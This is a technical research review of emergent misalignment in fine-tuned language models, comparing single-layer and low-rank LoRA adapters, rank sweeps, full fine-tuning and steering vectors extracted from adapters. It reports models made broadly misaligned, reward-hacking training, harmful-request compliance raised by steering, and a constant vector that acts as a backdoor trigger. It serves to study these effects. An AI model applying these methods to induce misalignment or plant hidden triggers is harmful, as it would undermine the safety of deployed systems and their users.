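Misalignment was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4. The obvious explanation is that the larger adapter had eight times as many parameters and could change the layer's output in more directions.

The scaling factor complicates the comparison between ranks. If Pepe and Tipirneni used the rank-stabilised formula and an α of 64, as reruns of the original recipe do, the multiplier was about 11.3 at rank 32 and 32 at rank 4. The smaller adapter's raw output would then have been amplified nearly three times as much, which could have helped it learn, or made its training less stable and the model less coherent. Without the settings, the two training set-ups may differ in more than rank.

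The result also covers only two ranks, 4 and 32. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* ran a wider sweep on the same model and found the most misalignment at ranks around 50, which is compatible with rank 32 producing more misalignment than rank 4.

### Single-layer runs by other groups

Other researchers have since made models misaligned by training one layer on harmful advice rather than insecure code. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between layers.

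The recipe they use comes from Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who released it in the same month as Pepe and Tipirneni's post. Epifano describes it as a rank-1 adapter on the MLP down-projection of layer 24 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The adapter's scaling factor is very large, at 512 in the released configuration and 256 in the paper.

Epifano trained this adapter on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples. He asked the model each of 56 questions 20 times, and repeated the procedure with three seeds. Rao and colleagues trained a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice and tested it on eight questions, with 50 answers to each.

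| Study | Model and layer | Harmful training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epifano | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, layer 24 | Medical advice | 28.2%, 29.6% and 27.6% of coherent answers |
| Epifano | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, layer 24 | Financial advice | Higher than for medical advice |
| Epifano | Gemma 4 12B, layer 24 | Medical advice | At least 5.9% |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, layer not stated | Financial advice | A large rise, shown only in plots |

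The Gemma figure is a lower bound, because correcting a quarter of the bad advice reduced the misalignment rate by 5.9 percentage points. The untrained Qwen model had a rate below 1 per cent.

Epifano's runs provide evidence that Pepe and Tipirneni's lack. Results from the three seeds differ by only two percentage points, so the effect is clearly not due to one lucky run. The adapter also learned its training task, since the quality of the model's answers to held-out medical questions fell from about 93 out of 100 to between 36 and 40. More than nine in ten of the model's answers to the 56 questions were coherent, so a single-layer adapter can cause a lot of misalignment without much damage to coherence.

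The 28 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 6.6 per cent for insecure code in the all-layer coder model, because the models, data and questions all differ. The choice of questions alone can have a large effect. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on their eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a set of 48.

Layer 24 of 48 is halfway up the model. In the coder model, the tested layer closest to halfway is layer 31, where Pepe and Tipirneni found only a moderate effect. Differences between the models and datasets might explain this, but the later results don't suggest that the middle of a network is a poor place to induce misalignment.

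In experiments by Rao and colleagues, about 40 examples of good financial advice at first seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and a second round of bad advice failed to bring it back. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. A similar problem with the data could affect the overall level of misalignment in the insecure-code runs, but it would not easily explain the differences between layers, because all eight adapters learned from the same examples.

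Training one layer is not always enough to teach the narrow behaviour. Epifano also tried the rank-1 recipe on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The rank-1 adapter raised the model's hacking score by 17.1 points, while a rank-32 adapter in every layer raised it by 44.1. The all-layer version did not become broadly misaligned either, with a misalignment rate below 1.5 per cent. The two adapters differed in rank, scaling and learning rate as well as in the number of layers, so a larger adapter in layer 24 might close the gap.

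## How adapter rank changes the effect

When Pepe and Tipirneni trained single layers on insecure code, misalignment was stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4. At higher ranks, misalignment might keep rising, or it might fall once the adapter is large enough to learn the coding task another way. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, expected misalignment to rise and then fall as rank increased, and tested this in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (June 2025).

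### The FAR.AI rank sweep

Cundy hypothesizes that the original model already contains a misaligned persona, a character it can write as, that prefers insecure code. Training can then reduce the error on the insecure examples either by building a specific skill of writing vulnerable code or by strengthening the persona. Cundy argues that a constrained method such as LoRA has little room to build new features, so it strengthens existing ones, which he compares to method acting. On this view, the model learns to write insecure code by becoming broadly misaligned, so the misalignment is not a side effect of that learning.

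He predicted from the hypothesis that misalignment would be highest at an intermediate rank. An adapter of very low rank would be unable to learn anything new, so it would cause little misalignment. An adapter of very high rank would behave much like full fine-tuning, which trains all the model's weights, and would learn the coding skill without needing the persona.

Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds at each rank, for a total of 54 models. He used the original team's training code, which puts adapters in every layer rather than just one. For each model, he measured the misalignment rate and the loss, or prediction error, on insecure code it had not seen in training.

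The loss fell steadily as rank rose, so the larger adapters learned the task better. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell, as predicted.

But the evidence for the peak is weak, and Cundy lists most of the reasons himself. The misalignment rate was only about 2 per cent. An experimenter would need roughly 2,300 answers from each model to distinguish a true rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent four times out of five, even before allowing for differences between seeds. Two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck, accounted for most of the effect. Most of the others produced little or no misalignment at any rank, and the questions about the unwanted husband and about gender roles did not follow the average pattern.

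Weight compression could also have produced some of the fall at high ranks. To fit the largest adapters into memory, Cundy compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each for all ranks above 192, which affects five of the 18 ranks. The compression may matter, since the blogger who trained this model with 4-bit weights found no emergent misalignment, but it cannot explain any fall between ranks 48 and 192.

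The coherence filter is harder to discount because it probably removed more answers at high ranks than at low ones. The loss fell as rank rose, and models with a lower loss more often answered in code. The judge tended to mark such answers as incoherent, which removed them from the count of misaligned answers.

Misalignment also remained statistically significant at the highest ranks. If the constraint were the only cause, and a rank of 512 imposed almost no constraint, misalignment should have disappeared at that rank. Cundy concludes that there may be other causes too.

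### How much an adapter can hold

The hypothesis depends on low-rank adapters being too small to learn the coding skill. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, offers a way to check this. It compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, tuning the learning rate separately for each condition.

On datasets of typical fine-tuning size, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss, provided the adapters covered all the layers, especially the MLPs, and had enough parameters for the information in the data. Adapters that were too small kept pace at first but then fell behind, and those with lower ranks fell behind earlier.

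Cundy's smallest adapters, at rank 2 in every layer, probably had room to memorise the entire training dataset. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. They estimate that a typical dataset contains about 1 bit of information per token, which is an upper bound on what a model needs to learn from it. If Cundy's rank-2 adapters covered all seven large matrices in each of the 64 layers, they had about 16.8 million parameters, enough to store about 33.6 million bits. The 6,000 training examples would have to average about 5,600 tokens each, or several hundred lines of code, to exceed that capacity.

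This is evidence, but not proof, that low-rank adapters had enough capacity for the skill. The 2-bit figure comes from long training on synthetic data, whereas the original recipe goes through the examples only once, so an adapter with enough capacity may still not learn the skill in that time.

A rank-1 adapter on the down-projection of one layer is far more constrained. With 32,768 parameters, it can store about 65,000 bits, or 11 bits per training example. The finding that LoRA matches full fine-tuning applies only when adapters cover all the layers, so it does not extend to this adapter.

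All the single-layer adapters in the insecure-code experiments have fewer parameters than any in Cundy's range. The largest, a rank-32 adapter on all seven matrices of one layer, would have a quarter as many parameters as his rank-2 adapters. If the number of parameters is the constraint, his prediction implies that this adapter should have caused little misalignment, but Pepe and Tipirneni found a strong effect in two layers of the same model, trained on the same data.

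The problem may be the prediction for low ranks rather than the idea of a persona. Strengthening something the model already represents may need only one direction, which even a rank-1 adapter can supply. In that case, misalignment should be highest at the lowest ranks.

#### A rank-1 adapter for reasoning

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) tested how much rank-1 adapters can do when every layer has them. They put adapters on all seven matrices in each layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They then compared the result with full fine-tuning on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH500) and a science test (GPQA-Diamond).

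| Test | Original model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The lowest of the three shares is also the least certain, because AIME has only 30 questions. The scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers, so the shortfall from full fine-tuning is three questions.

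Rank 1 is also less restrictive here because the model has 448 adapted matrices, so the adapters can write 448 separate directions, compared with one for a single rank-1 adapter. The adapters have about 8.4 million parameters in total, enough to store about 17 million bits at the estimated 2 bits per parameter. The training data contained roughly 10 million tokens, so capacity may not have been a limit.

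When Ward and colleagues removed the attention adapters, the fine-tuned model still did better than the original. Removing the MLP adapters hurt performance much more and left the model worse than the original on one test. Thinking Machines similarly found that adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs, even with the same number of parameters.

The reasoning result is consistent with Cundy's hypothesis that small adapters mainly draw on what a model already has, since 1,000 examples are unlikely to teach mathematics from scratch. But full fine-tuning on the same examples improved the scores slightly more, so the experiment provides no evidence that low rank leads to a different kind of learning, which the hypothesis requires.

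### Why rank is hard to isolate

Changing an adapter's rank usually changes the size of its training steps as well. Thinking Machines explain how by writing the product BA as a sum of r rank-1 terms, one for each column of B and the matching row of A:

BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ

Each term starts with random numbers drawn from the same distribution, so the first training step changes each term by the same average amount, Δ. The sum of the r terms then changes by rΔ, and multiplying by α/r makes the change to the weight matrix αΔ, which doesn't depend on the rank. With the standard scaling, adapters of different ranks therefore start learning at the same speed. In the experiments, their learning curves were so alike at first that the researchers suspected a bug, and the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

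This helps interpret the self-description results of Bozoukov and colleagues. The α/r of their rank-1 adapters was 512 times as large as that of the all-layer adapters if those had rank 64, and 256 times as large if they had rank 32.

Those factors exaggerate the difference in training, because the larger adapter sums 32 or 64 terms before the multiplication. By the argument above, the first step depends on α, not α/r. The learning rates were the same, and α was 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 32 for the larger one. The first change to each adapted matrix was therefore about eight times as large for the rank-1 adapter, whether the larger adapter's rank was 32 or 64. That is still a large advantage, and it may partly explain why one direction in one layer did so well.

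Bozoukov and colleagues cite *LoRA Without Regret* for the claim that rank-1 adapters with a large enough α can approximate higher-rank ones. But *LoRA Without Regret* reports its rank-1 result only for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a reward for each answer, and its experiments all used an α of 32. Thinking Machines argue that a single reward carries only about 1 bit of information, so a tiny adapter can hold everything the training provides. Fine-tuning on written examples supplies far more information, and low-rank adapters fell behind in those experiments.

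With rank-stabilised LoRA, which the original insecure-code recipe uses, the first change to the weight matrix is instead

(α/√r) × rΔ = α√r Δ

which grows with rank. If Cundy kept α and the learning rate fixed, the first steps at rank 512 were 16 times as large as those at rank 2. Larger steps could by themselves explain why the loss fell steadily. They might also explain the peak, if small steps barely changed the model and large ones turned most of its answers into code. The same calculation applies to the single-layer runs at ranks 4 and 32. If they used this variant, the rank-32 adapter took first steps about 2.8 times as large, despite its smaller multiplier.

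Experimenters can address this by searching for the best learning rate at each rank, as Thinking Machines did. Cundy reports no such search. The two set-ups in the financial-advice experiments by Rao and colleagues differ in even more ways: one has a single rank-1 adapter with an α of 256, and the other has rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices, an α of 64 and half the learning rate. Any difference in their results could come from rank, scaling, placement or learning rate.

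An adapter's chosen rank may not describe what it learned. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping) reports that LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than the rank chosen for them. Stable rank measures how evenly a matrix spreads its effect over different directions. It is the sum of the squared singular values (the matrix's strengths in each direction) divided by the largest of those squares. A rank-64 adapter with one direction of strength 10 and 63 of strength 1 has a stable rank of 163/100, or about 1.6, so it is much closer to a rank-1 adapter than to one that uses 64 directions equally. Cundy gives only the chosen ranks, so it is unclear how much the adapters in his sweep actually differed.

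### Later sweeps disagree

Two studies from 2026 varied rank again, and neither found that the effect peaked at a middle rank. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt fine-tuned general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the insecure code. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tested three ranks on each of three datasets.

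| Study | Training data | Ranks | Seeds at each rank | Misalignment as rank rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy | Insecure code | 18 ranks, 2 to 512 | 3 | Rises to about rank 50, then falls |
| Drake and Eberstadt, 32B model | Insecure code | 1, 8, 32, 64 | 1 | Falls from 10.4% to 1.3% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, 14B and 7B models | Insecure code | 1, 8, 32, 64 | 1 | Flat, at about 2% or less |
| *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* | Insecure code, bad medical advice, sycophancy | 4, 16, 128 | 1 | Rises |

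The rate for the 32B model fell as rank rose, from 10.4 to 7.4, 5.1 and 1.3 per cent of all 800 answers at each rank. This model, too, answered in code more often at higher ranks, and prose fell from about 80 per cent of answers to 12 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt therefore also calculated the rate among coherent prose answers, which fell from 15.8 to 3.1 per cent. The shift towards code cannot be the whole explanation, although the last figure may rest on only about three answers, since 12 per cent of the 800 answers at rank 64 is 96.

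Drake and Eberstadt explain the steady fall from rank 1 in almost the same way as Cundy explains his peak near rank 50. An adapter of low rank cannot easily build a separate circuit for insecure code, so training uses the persona instead, and a higher rank removes the need to. They and Cundy thus take different results as support for nearly the same idea. To test it properly, someone would first need to establish, without looking at misalignment, the rank at which an adapter becomes large enough to learn the skill.

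The paper's own measure of that skill, the rate of insecure code, was 1.4 per cent at rank 1, 3.2 at rank 8, 1.4 at rank 32 and 5.4 at rank 64. This evidence is inconclusive, because only the rank 64 figure suggests that higher rank improved the skill.

Differences between the experiments may explain some of the disagreement. Cundy used the coder model, while Drake and Eberstadt used the general-purpose one with a plain prompt format instead of the chat format. Drake and Eberstadt also do not state which α they used at each rank. The third study tested no rank between 16 and 128, so it could have missed a peak near 50. But the rise from rank 4 to rank 16 conflicts with a steady fall from rank 1 as a general rule. Both later studies used only one seed at each rank, so the disagreement could also be due to chance.

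### Comparisons with full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning would test more directly whether the rank constraint causes misalignment, but it needed too much memory for Cundy to run, so he used high-rank LoRA instead. High-rank LoRA may not be equivalent to full fine-tuning, since Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different singular value structures. The misalignment Cundy saw at rank 512 therefore does not necessarily mean that unconstrained training would cause it too.

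Drake and Eberstadt trained the general-purpose 32B chat model on the insecure code using full fine-tuning and rank-32 adapters in every layer, with four seeds of each. After full fine-tuning, 0.3 per cent of answers were misaligned, against 3.4 per cent with the adapters. When they varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, full fine-tuning never produced misalignment in more than 1.6 per cent of coherent prose answers. This is the best evidence so far for the constrained-optimisation hypothesis, stronger than either rank sweep.

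They also tested whether other constraints have the same effect as low rank, by repeating full fine-tuning with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. Misalignment stayed at about 1 per cent or below, which they take to mean that the size of the change is not what matters. However, the penalty also cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9 per cent to 1.1 per cent or less. This makes the test weak, because the models did not learn to write insecure code, the task a persona would have helped with.

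Another of their experiments directly tested whether the persona helps with the training task. They computed a persona direction by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned answers. Steering the original chat model along this direction lowered its loss on the insecure training code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. Strengthening the persona therefore reduces the training loss, as the hypothesis requires. However, the slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the benefit was not specific to insecure code.

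With other training data, misalignment appears even under full fine-tuning. Bad medical advice made about 22 per cent of the 32B model's answers misaligned, risky financial advice 13.9 per cent and advice on extreme sports 6.4 per cent. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports rates between 17 and 37 per cent for full fine-tuning across all 24 conditions with dangerous data, and interprets the results to mean that low rank suppresses misalignment. This is the opposite of Cundy's concern that LoRA might carry risks that ordinary training does not.

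Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the training data decide which of these happens. In their account, bad medical advice is already so close to broad misalignment that a model trained on it becomes misaligned by any method. Insecure code is further away, and only a constrained method learns it through the persona. They offer this explanation as a proposal, because their direct measure of distance barely separates the two datasets. They also cite a finding that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o. To explain this, they have to suppose that insecure code is closer to misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B, but they cannot measure the distance in a closed model.

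## What a one-layer adapter adds to the activations

An adapter in one layer affects the rest of the model only through the vectors it adds to that layer's output. Researchers can record those vectors at each token and compare them. If they are all nearly the same, a fixed steering vector should be able to replace the adapter.

### The rank-1 case

For an input x, a rank-1 adapter adds α(a·x)b. This output always lies along b, and the input determines its size and sign. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which studies image generators, describes a rank-1 adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

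The effect depends heavily on how much that weight varies. Suppose each input has only two numbers, and let b = (3, 4) and α = 1. Here are two adapters with different values of a, applied to the same three tokens.

| Token | Input x | Output if a = (1, 0) | Output if a = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 1.0) | (6.0, 8.0) | (3.0, 4.0) |
| 2 | (2.1, −1.0) | (6.3, 8.4) | (−3.0, −4.0) |
| 3 | (1.9, 0.1) | (5.7, 7.6) | (0.3, 0.4) |
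| Average | | (6.0, 8.0) | (0.1, 0.13) |

With a = (1, 0), the push is nearly unconditional. The adapter adds about (6, 8) to every token's activation, and a steering vector of (6, 8) would match it to within 5 per cent. With a = (0, 1), the push is conditional, because it moves tokens 1 and 2 in opposite directions. Its average is close to zero, so a steering vector made by averaging would do almost nothing.

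LoRA has no constant term, so an adapter can add the same vector to every token's activations only if the inputs have something in common for *a* to pick up, such as the first number in the example, which is always about 2.

Researchers usually compare the added vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. At rank 1, any two non-zero outputs have a cosine of exactly 1 or −1, whatever the adapter has learned. Both adapters in the table therefore produce such cosines, though only one resembles a steering vector. Researchers have to compare the signs and sizes of the pushes to tell them apart.

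The rank-1 adapters that Ward and colleagues trained for reasoning include examples of conditional pushes. One responds most strongly to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables and another to the position numbers in molecule names. They chose these examples because they were easy to interpret, and a language model rated only 22 per cent of the adapters as responding to one clear thing. When they tried steering with the adapters' directions, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see much effect, and the results were inconclusive. A constant push may be a poor substitute for one that normally acts on a few particular words.

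### Higher ranks

An adapter of rank r adds r such terms together. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats them as a set of conditional steering vectors, in which the rows of A set the strengths and the columns of B give the directions. The difficulty is that the individual pairs are not unique. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that, for any invertible r × r matrix M,

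BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so a different set of rows and columns can give exactly the same adapter. A researcher who interprets one column of B by itself may be interpreting an accident of training. At rank 1, M is a single number, so b is fixed except for its length and sign.

That makes b easy to follow during training, but its movements can mislead. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* reports that Turner and colleagues linked a rotation of b to the onset of emergent misalignment, and that later work found the same rotation when training on harmless data.

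M does not affect the adapter's whole outputs, so comparing them avoids the uniqueness problem. At rank 64, the output of an adapter on the down-projection can point anywhere in a 64-dimensional space. The average absolute cosine between two random directions is about 0.1 at rank 64, 0.14 at rank 32 and 0.42 at rank 4. Cosines near ±1 are guaranteed at rank 1, but at rank 32 or 64 they show that the outputs lie close to a single line even though the rank allows many other directions.

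Even then, the similarity may not come from training. If the adapter's inputs closely resemble one another, almost any adapter will produce similar outputs. Measuring how similar the inputs are would be a useful control.

### Extracting a steering vector

Wang and colleagues turn a single-layer adapter into a steering vector as follows, and other groups have used variations of the method.

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtract one model's output at the adapted layer from the other's, token by token. The models are identical up to that layer, so the difference is exactly what the adapter adds.
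2. Calculate the cosine between every pair of difference vectors.
3. If the cosines are high, combine the vectors into one. One way is to scale each to length 1 and average them. Another is to take their first principal component, which is the direction along which they vary most.
4. Add the result to the original model's activations at that layer and test whether the behaviour appears.

The text should include passages unrelated to the training task. If an adapter trained on risky choices adds the same vector to the activations for a passage of naval history, then the addition does not depend on the text containing a choice.

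The two ways of combining the vectors can give different results. Averaging fails if the vectors point in opposite directions and cancel. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so if an adapter adds almost the same vector everywhere, the analysis may remove that shared vector and keep only the remaining variation. This does not matter at rank 1, because the variation also lies along b.

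### Results for risk, functions and cities

Wang and colleagues compared the difference vectors at 40 tokens, 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar and 20 from a training example, which gives 780 pairs. They left out the earliest tokens, where the vectors were sometimes much larger. For risk, functions and cities, almost all the pairs had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value, although the adapters had rank 64.

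These results show that each adapter had learned a single direction, but because they ignore signs, its push could still depend on the input. The interim version of the experiment, which used rank-4 adapters, kept the signs. On about 90 tokens of an encyclopaedia passage on poetry, the safe-choice adapter in layer 22 pushed every token except the first in nearly the same direction, with cosines close to 1.

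Steering with the extracted vectors also changed the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues set each vector's strength to the adapter's average push along that direction, without amplifying it. For the function 3x + 2, steering in the early layers could match the adapter, but the results varied more and generalised less well.

#### Reading the vectors as words

Multiplying a steering vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. For the vector from the model trained on safe choices, the top ten tokens included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", words for reduction in several languages, and "clarinet". In the interim version, the tokens the vector suppressed most included "thrilling", "thrill" and "exhilarating".

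The scores are small, with a maximum of 0.08 in the paper and 0.10 in the interim version. By a rough calculation, the best match for a random direction among Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens would score about 0.07. The evidence is therefore the shared meaning of the words, since chance would not put so many words for caution and reduction in one list.

The vector from the adapter that taught the model about Tokyo had a top score of 0.072, about what chance would give, and its top tokens included "teger", "URI" and "engender". The readout skips all the later layers, so it can miss a vector that works by changing what those layers compute.

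#### Training the vector directly

Researchers can also train a steering vector instead of an adapter, keeping the whole model frozen. Wang and colleagues found that such vectors matched or outperformed the adapters on risk, functions and cities. For risk, they added the vector only at the last token before the answer. For functions and cities, they added it only at the codename, which imposed a condition that the vector itself did not contain.

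In the interim version, the trained vector for safe choices had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the extracted one, which puts them about 60 degrees apart. That similarity is still far above chance, since random directions in Gemma's 3,840-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The trained vector was also much harder to interpret. Its top tokens included "titleImageUrl" and "JDBC", a term from database programming.

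The vectors for functions varied even more. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function with different random seeds, the vectors had low cosines with one another. They were also unlike the obvious candidate, the average activation for the real concept minus the activation for the codename. That candidate also worked well in early layers. Many different vectors can evidently produce the same behaviour, so a low cosine between two vectors does not show that they do different things.

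In Gemma 3, the description "adding a constant vector" is also only approximate. The model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Wang and colleagues added their vectors before the rescaling. The vectors' contribution to the stream therefore varies somewhat with the rest of the MLP's output.

### Results for self-description

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated both kinds of steering for models that describe their own behaviour. They extracted the first principal component from the last 20 tokens and also trained vectors directly. The table compares the self-description scores from both methods with those of the adapters.

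| Setting | Rank-1 adapter | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky decisions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The trained vectors did at least as well as the adapters in every setting. A single constant vector can therefore make the coder model describe its code as insecure about as often as the adapter does.

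The extracted vectors should be easy to interpret. With a rank-1 adapter, every difference vector is a multiple of b, so the first principal component has to be b or −b. Steering with it only replaces the varying multiplier a·x with a constant. The drop from 0.85 to 0.76 on insecure code would then show how much the adapter gains from varying this multiplier.

Bozoukov and colleagues trained the same coder model on risky decisions as well as on insecure code and compared the resulting vectors. The risk adapter's b had a cosine of 0.02 with the code adapter's b, but −0.27 with the code adapter's principal component. The two cosines would have the same size if that component were the code adapter's b or −b, so the difference casts doubt on this. Bozoukov and colleagues do not explain the difference. The components may come from another training run or from another point in the network.

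#### Whether each domain has its own direction

The nine cosines between risk vectors and code vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Bozoukov and colleagues describe them as near zero and conclude that self-awareness has a separate representation in each domain. But vectors for a single function can also have low cosines with one another, so these cosines are weak evidence for separate representations.

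They also removed the component along each code vector from the risk vectors and steered with what was left. The scores stayed between 0.92 and 1.00. This result was almost guaranteed, because even where the cosine was −0.27, the removal shortened the vector by only about 4 per cent.

The control experiment with vectors from the wrong domain was a better test for a shared effect, because it measured behaviour directly and would have shown such an effect even between vectors with low cosines. There was little sign of one, since vectors from the wrong domain gave correct descriptions in at most 22 per cent of answers.

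### Results for emergent misalignment

Pepe and Tipirneni used a similar method on the coder model they had trained on insecure code. They recorded the difference vectors on the first two stanzas of Thomas Gray's "Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard". The vectors from the rank-32 adapters were more alike than those from the rank-4 adapters, the opposite of what chance would produce if the adapters were on the down-projection alone. They therefore used only the rank-32 adapters. For each layer, they kept the difference vectors with above-average similarity to the rest and averaged them.

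They then added each average to the original model at increasing strengths, looking for one that caused misalignment without making the model completely incoherent.

| Layer | Multiplier used | Tokens closest to the vector | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 150 | "Think", "sheer" | Yes |
| 31 | 35 | "Miracle", "lavoro", "useParams" | Yes |
| 41 | 20 | "=", ")" | Yes |
| 51 | None worked | Forms of "assistant" | No |

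None of the vectors is readable as anything like "evil" or "harm", but steering with three of them had a recognisable effect. The models steered at layers 21 and 31 demeaned women and gave totalitarian answers about ruling the world. All three models suggested scams, robbery or similar crimes to a user who wanted to make money quickly. Some also wrote suspicious code, so the vectors seem to have carried part of the trained skill.

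However, Pepe and Tipirneni could match the adapter's level of misalignment only by raising the steering strength until the steered model was less coherent than the fine-tuned one. They therefore suspect that misalignment involves several directions or layers.

#### The size of the multipliers

A multiplier of 1 corresponds to the average of what the adapter adds to the activations on the poem, taken over the tokens that were kept. The layer-21 adapter made the model misaligned at its normal strength, but the vector taken from it had to be scaled to 150 times that average to have the same effect. This suggests that the vector poorly approximates what the adapter adds when the model answers a question.

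One possible reason is the choice of text, since the adapter may change the activations only slightly on eighteenth-century verse and much more on a user's question. Another is that only a small part of the vector points in a direction that affects the behaviour. If its cosine with that direction is 0.1, the irrelevant part of the vector is about ten times as large as the useful part. Multiplying the vector by 150 amplifies both, which would explain the loss of coherence.

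Pepe and Tipirneni suggest that the vectors from earlier layers may need higher multipliers because they are small relative to the activations there. That may explain some of the difference between layers, but it does not fully explain why the multipliers are so large, because the adapter adds its output to the same activations and needs no amplification. Pepe and Tipirneni also do not report the lengths of the vectors, so the multipliers alone do not show which layer needed the larger addition. For example, a vector of length 0.2 multiplied by 150 adds as much to the activations as one of length 1.5 multiplied by 20.

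High cosine similarity between difference vectors doesn't mean they have anything to do with misalignment. At layer 51, the vectors were very similar to one another, but steering with their average caused no misalignment, and the adapter itself caused little or none. The average vector was furthest from "Certainly" and "Sure", so the adapter may simply have learned to skip the usual polite opening, since the training replies consist of code.

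#### Evidence for a single direction

The rank-1 adapters that other groups have trained on harmful advice suggest that misalignment does not need several directions. Epifano's adapter can add only multiples of one vector b, yet it made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct broadly misaligned. In that model, one direction in one layer is enough, though its strength may have to vary from token to token. Training the coder model on insecure code could still require more than one direction.

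Cao and colleagues also had more success with steering on the coder model. They fine-tuned all its layers on insecure code and recorded the activation differences on the coding requests from the training data rather than on unrelated text. They then averaged these differences, multiplied the averages by 3, and added them to four adjacent layers of the original model. The table shows how many harmful requests from two collections led to coherent, harmful replies.

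| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Original with steering | 57.5% | 62.0% |

This suggests that better extraction can produce a much more effective vector, but the experiment differs from Pepe and Tipirneni's. It measures whether the model complies with harmful requests, while emergent misalignment is usually tested with innocent questions. The steering is also stronger than its multiplier of 3 suggests. Each layer's difference already includes what earlier layers added, so steering four layers in a row adds roughly 12 times the average difference to the residual stream.

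A control on another model, Qwen3.5-27B, suggests that the insecure code was responsible. Vectors from a version trained on insecure code caused harmful replies to 23.3 and 35.3 per cent of the requests, while vectors from a version trained on secure code caused none. The secure-code version itself gave harmful replies to 9.9 and 15.0 per cent of the requests.

In the same model, Cao and colleagues tested how much of the average vector they needed. When they kept only the part along the first principal component and restored the original length, none of the replies to the StrongREJECT requests was both harmful and coherent. With ten components, 13.4 per cent were. Each layer received one fixed vector in both cases, so the first test failed because the first principal component was the wrong vector, not because the behaviour needs ten separate vectors. A researcher who had tried only that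 component would have wrongly concluded that steering does not work.

Pepe and Tipirneni's results therefore seem to reflect their vectors more than misalignment in general. A better test would train a steering vector in one layer directly on the insecure code, as Wang and colleagues did for risk. Cao and colleagues cite related work by Dunefsky and Cohan, who optimised vectors to make a model write vulnerable code and found that these vectors also led to harmful answers to unrelated questions.

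### How a constant vector can create a backdoor

In one task, the model learns a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Here, a trigger phrase switches the model from safe to risky choices. The model with a steering vector chose correctly on nearly all unseen examples, as did the models with adapters, even though Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger.

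The likely explanation is attention. To decide how much to copy from each earlier token, an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) computes a query from the last token and a key from each earlier one. The more closely the query matches a key, the more the head copies from that token. Leaving out some rescaling, the query is Qh, where h is the last token's vector and Q is a weight matrix. Adding a steering vector v changes the score for an earlier token with key k from

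(Qh)·k

to

(Qh)·k + (Qv)·k

The vector v is the same in every prompt, but the extra term also depends on k, and therefore on which earlier tokens the prompt contains. If Qv closely matches the trigger's key, the last token will attend strongly to the trigger whenever it is present.

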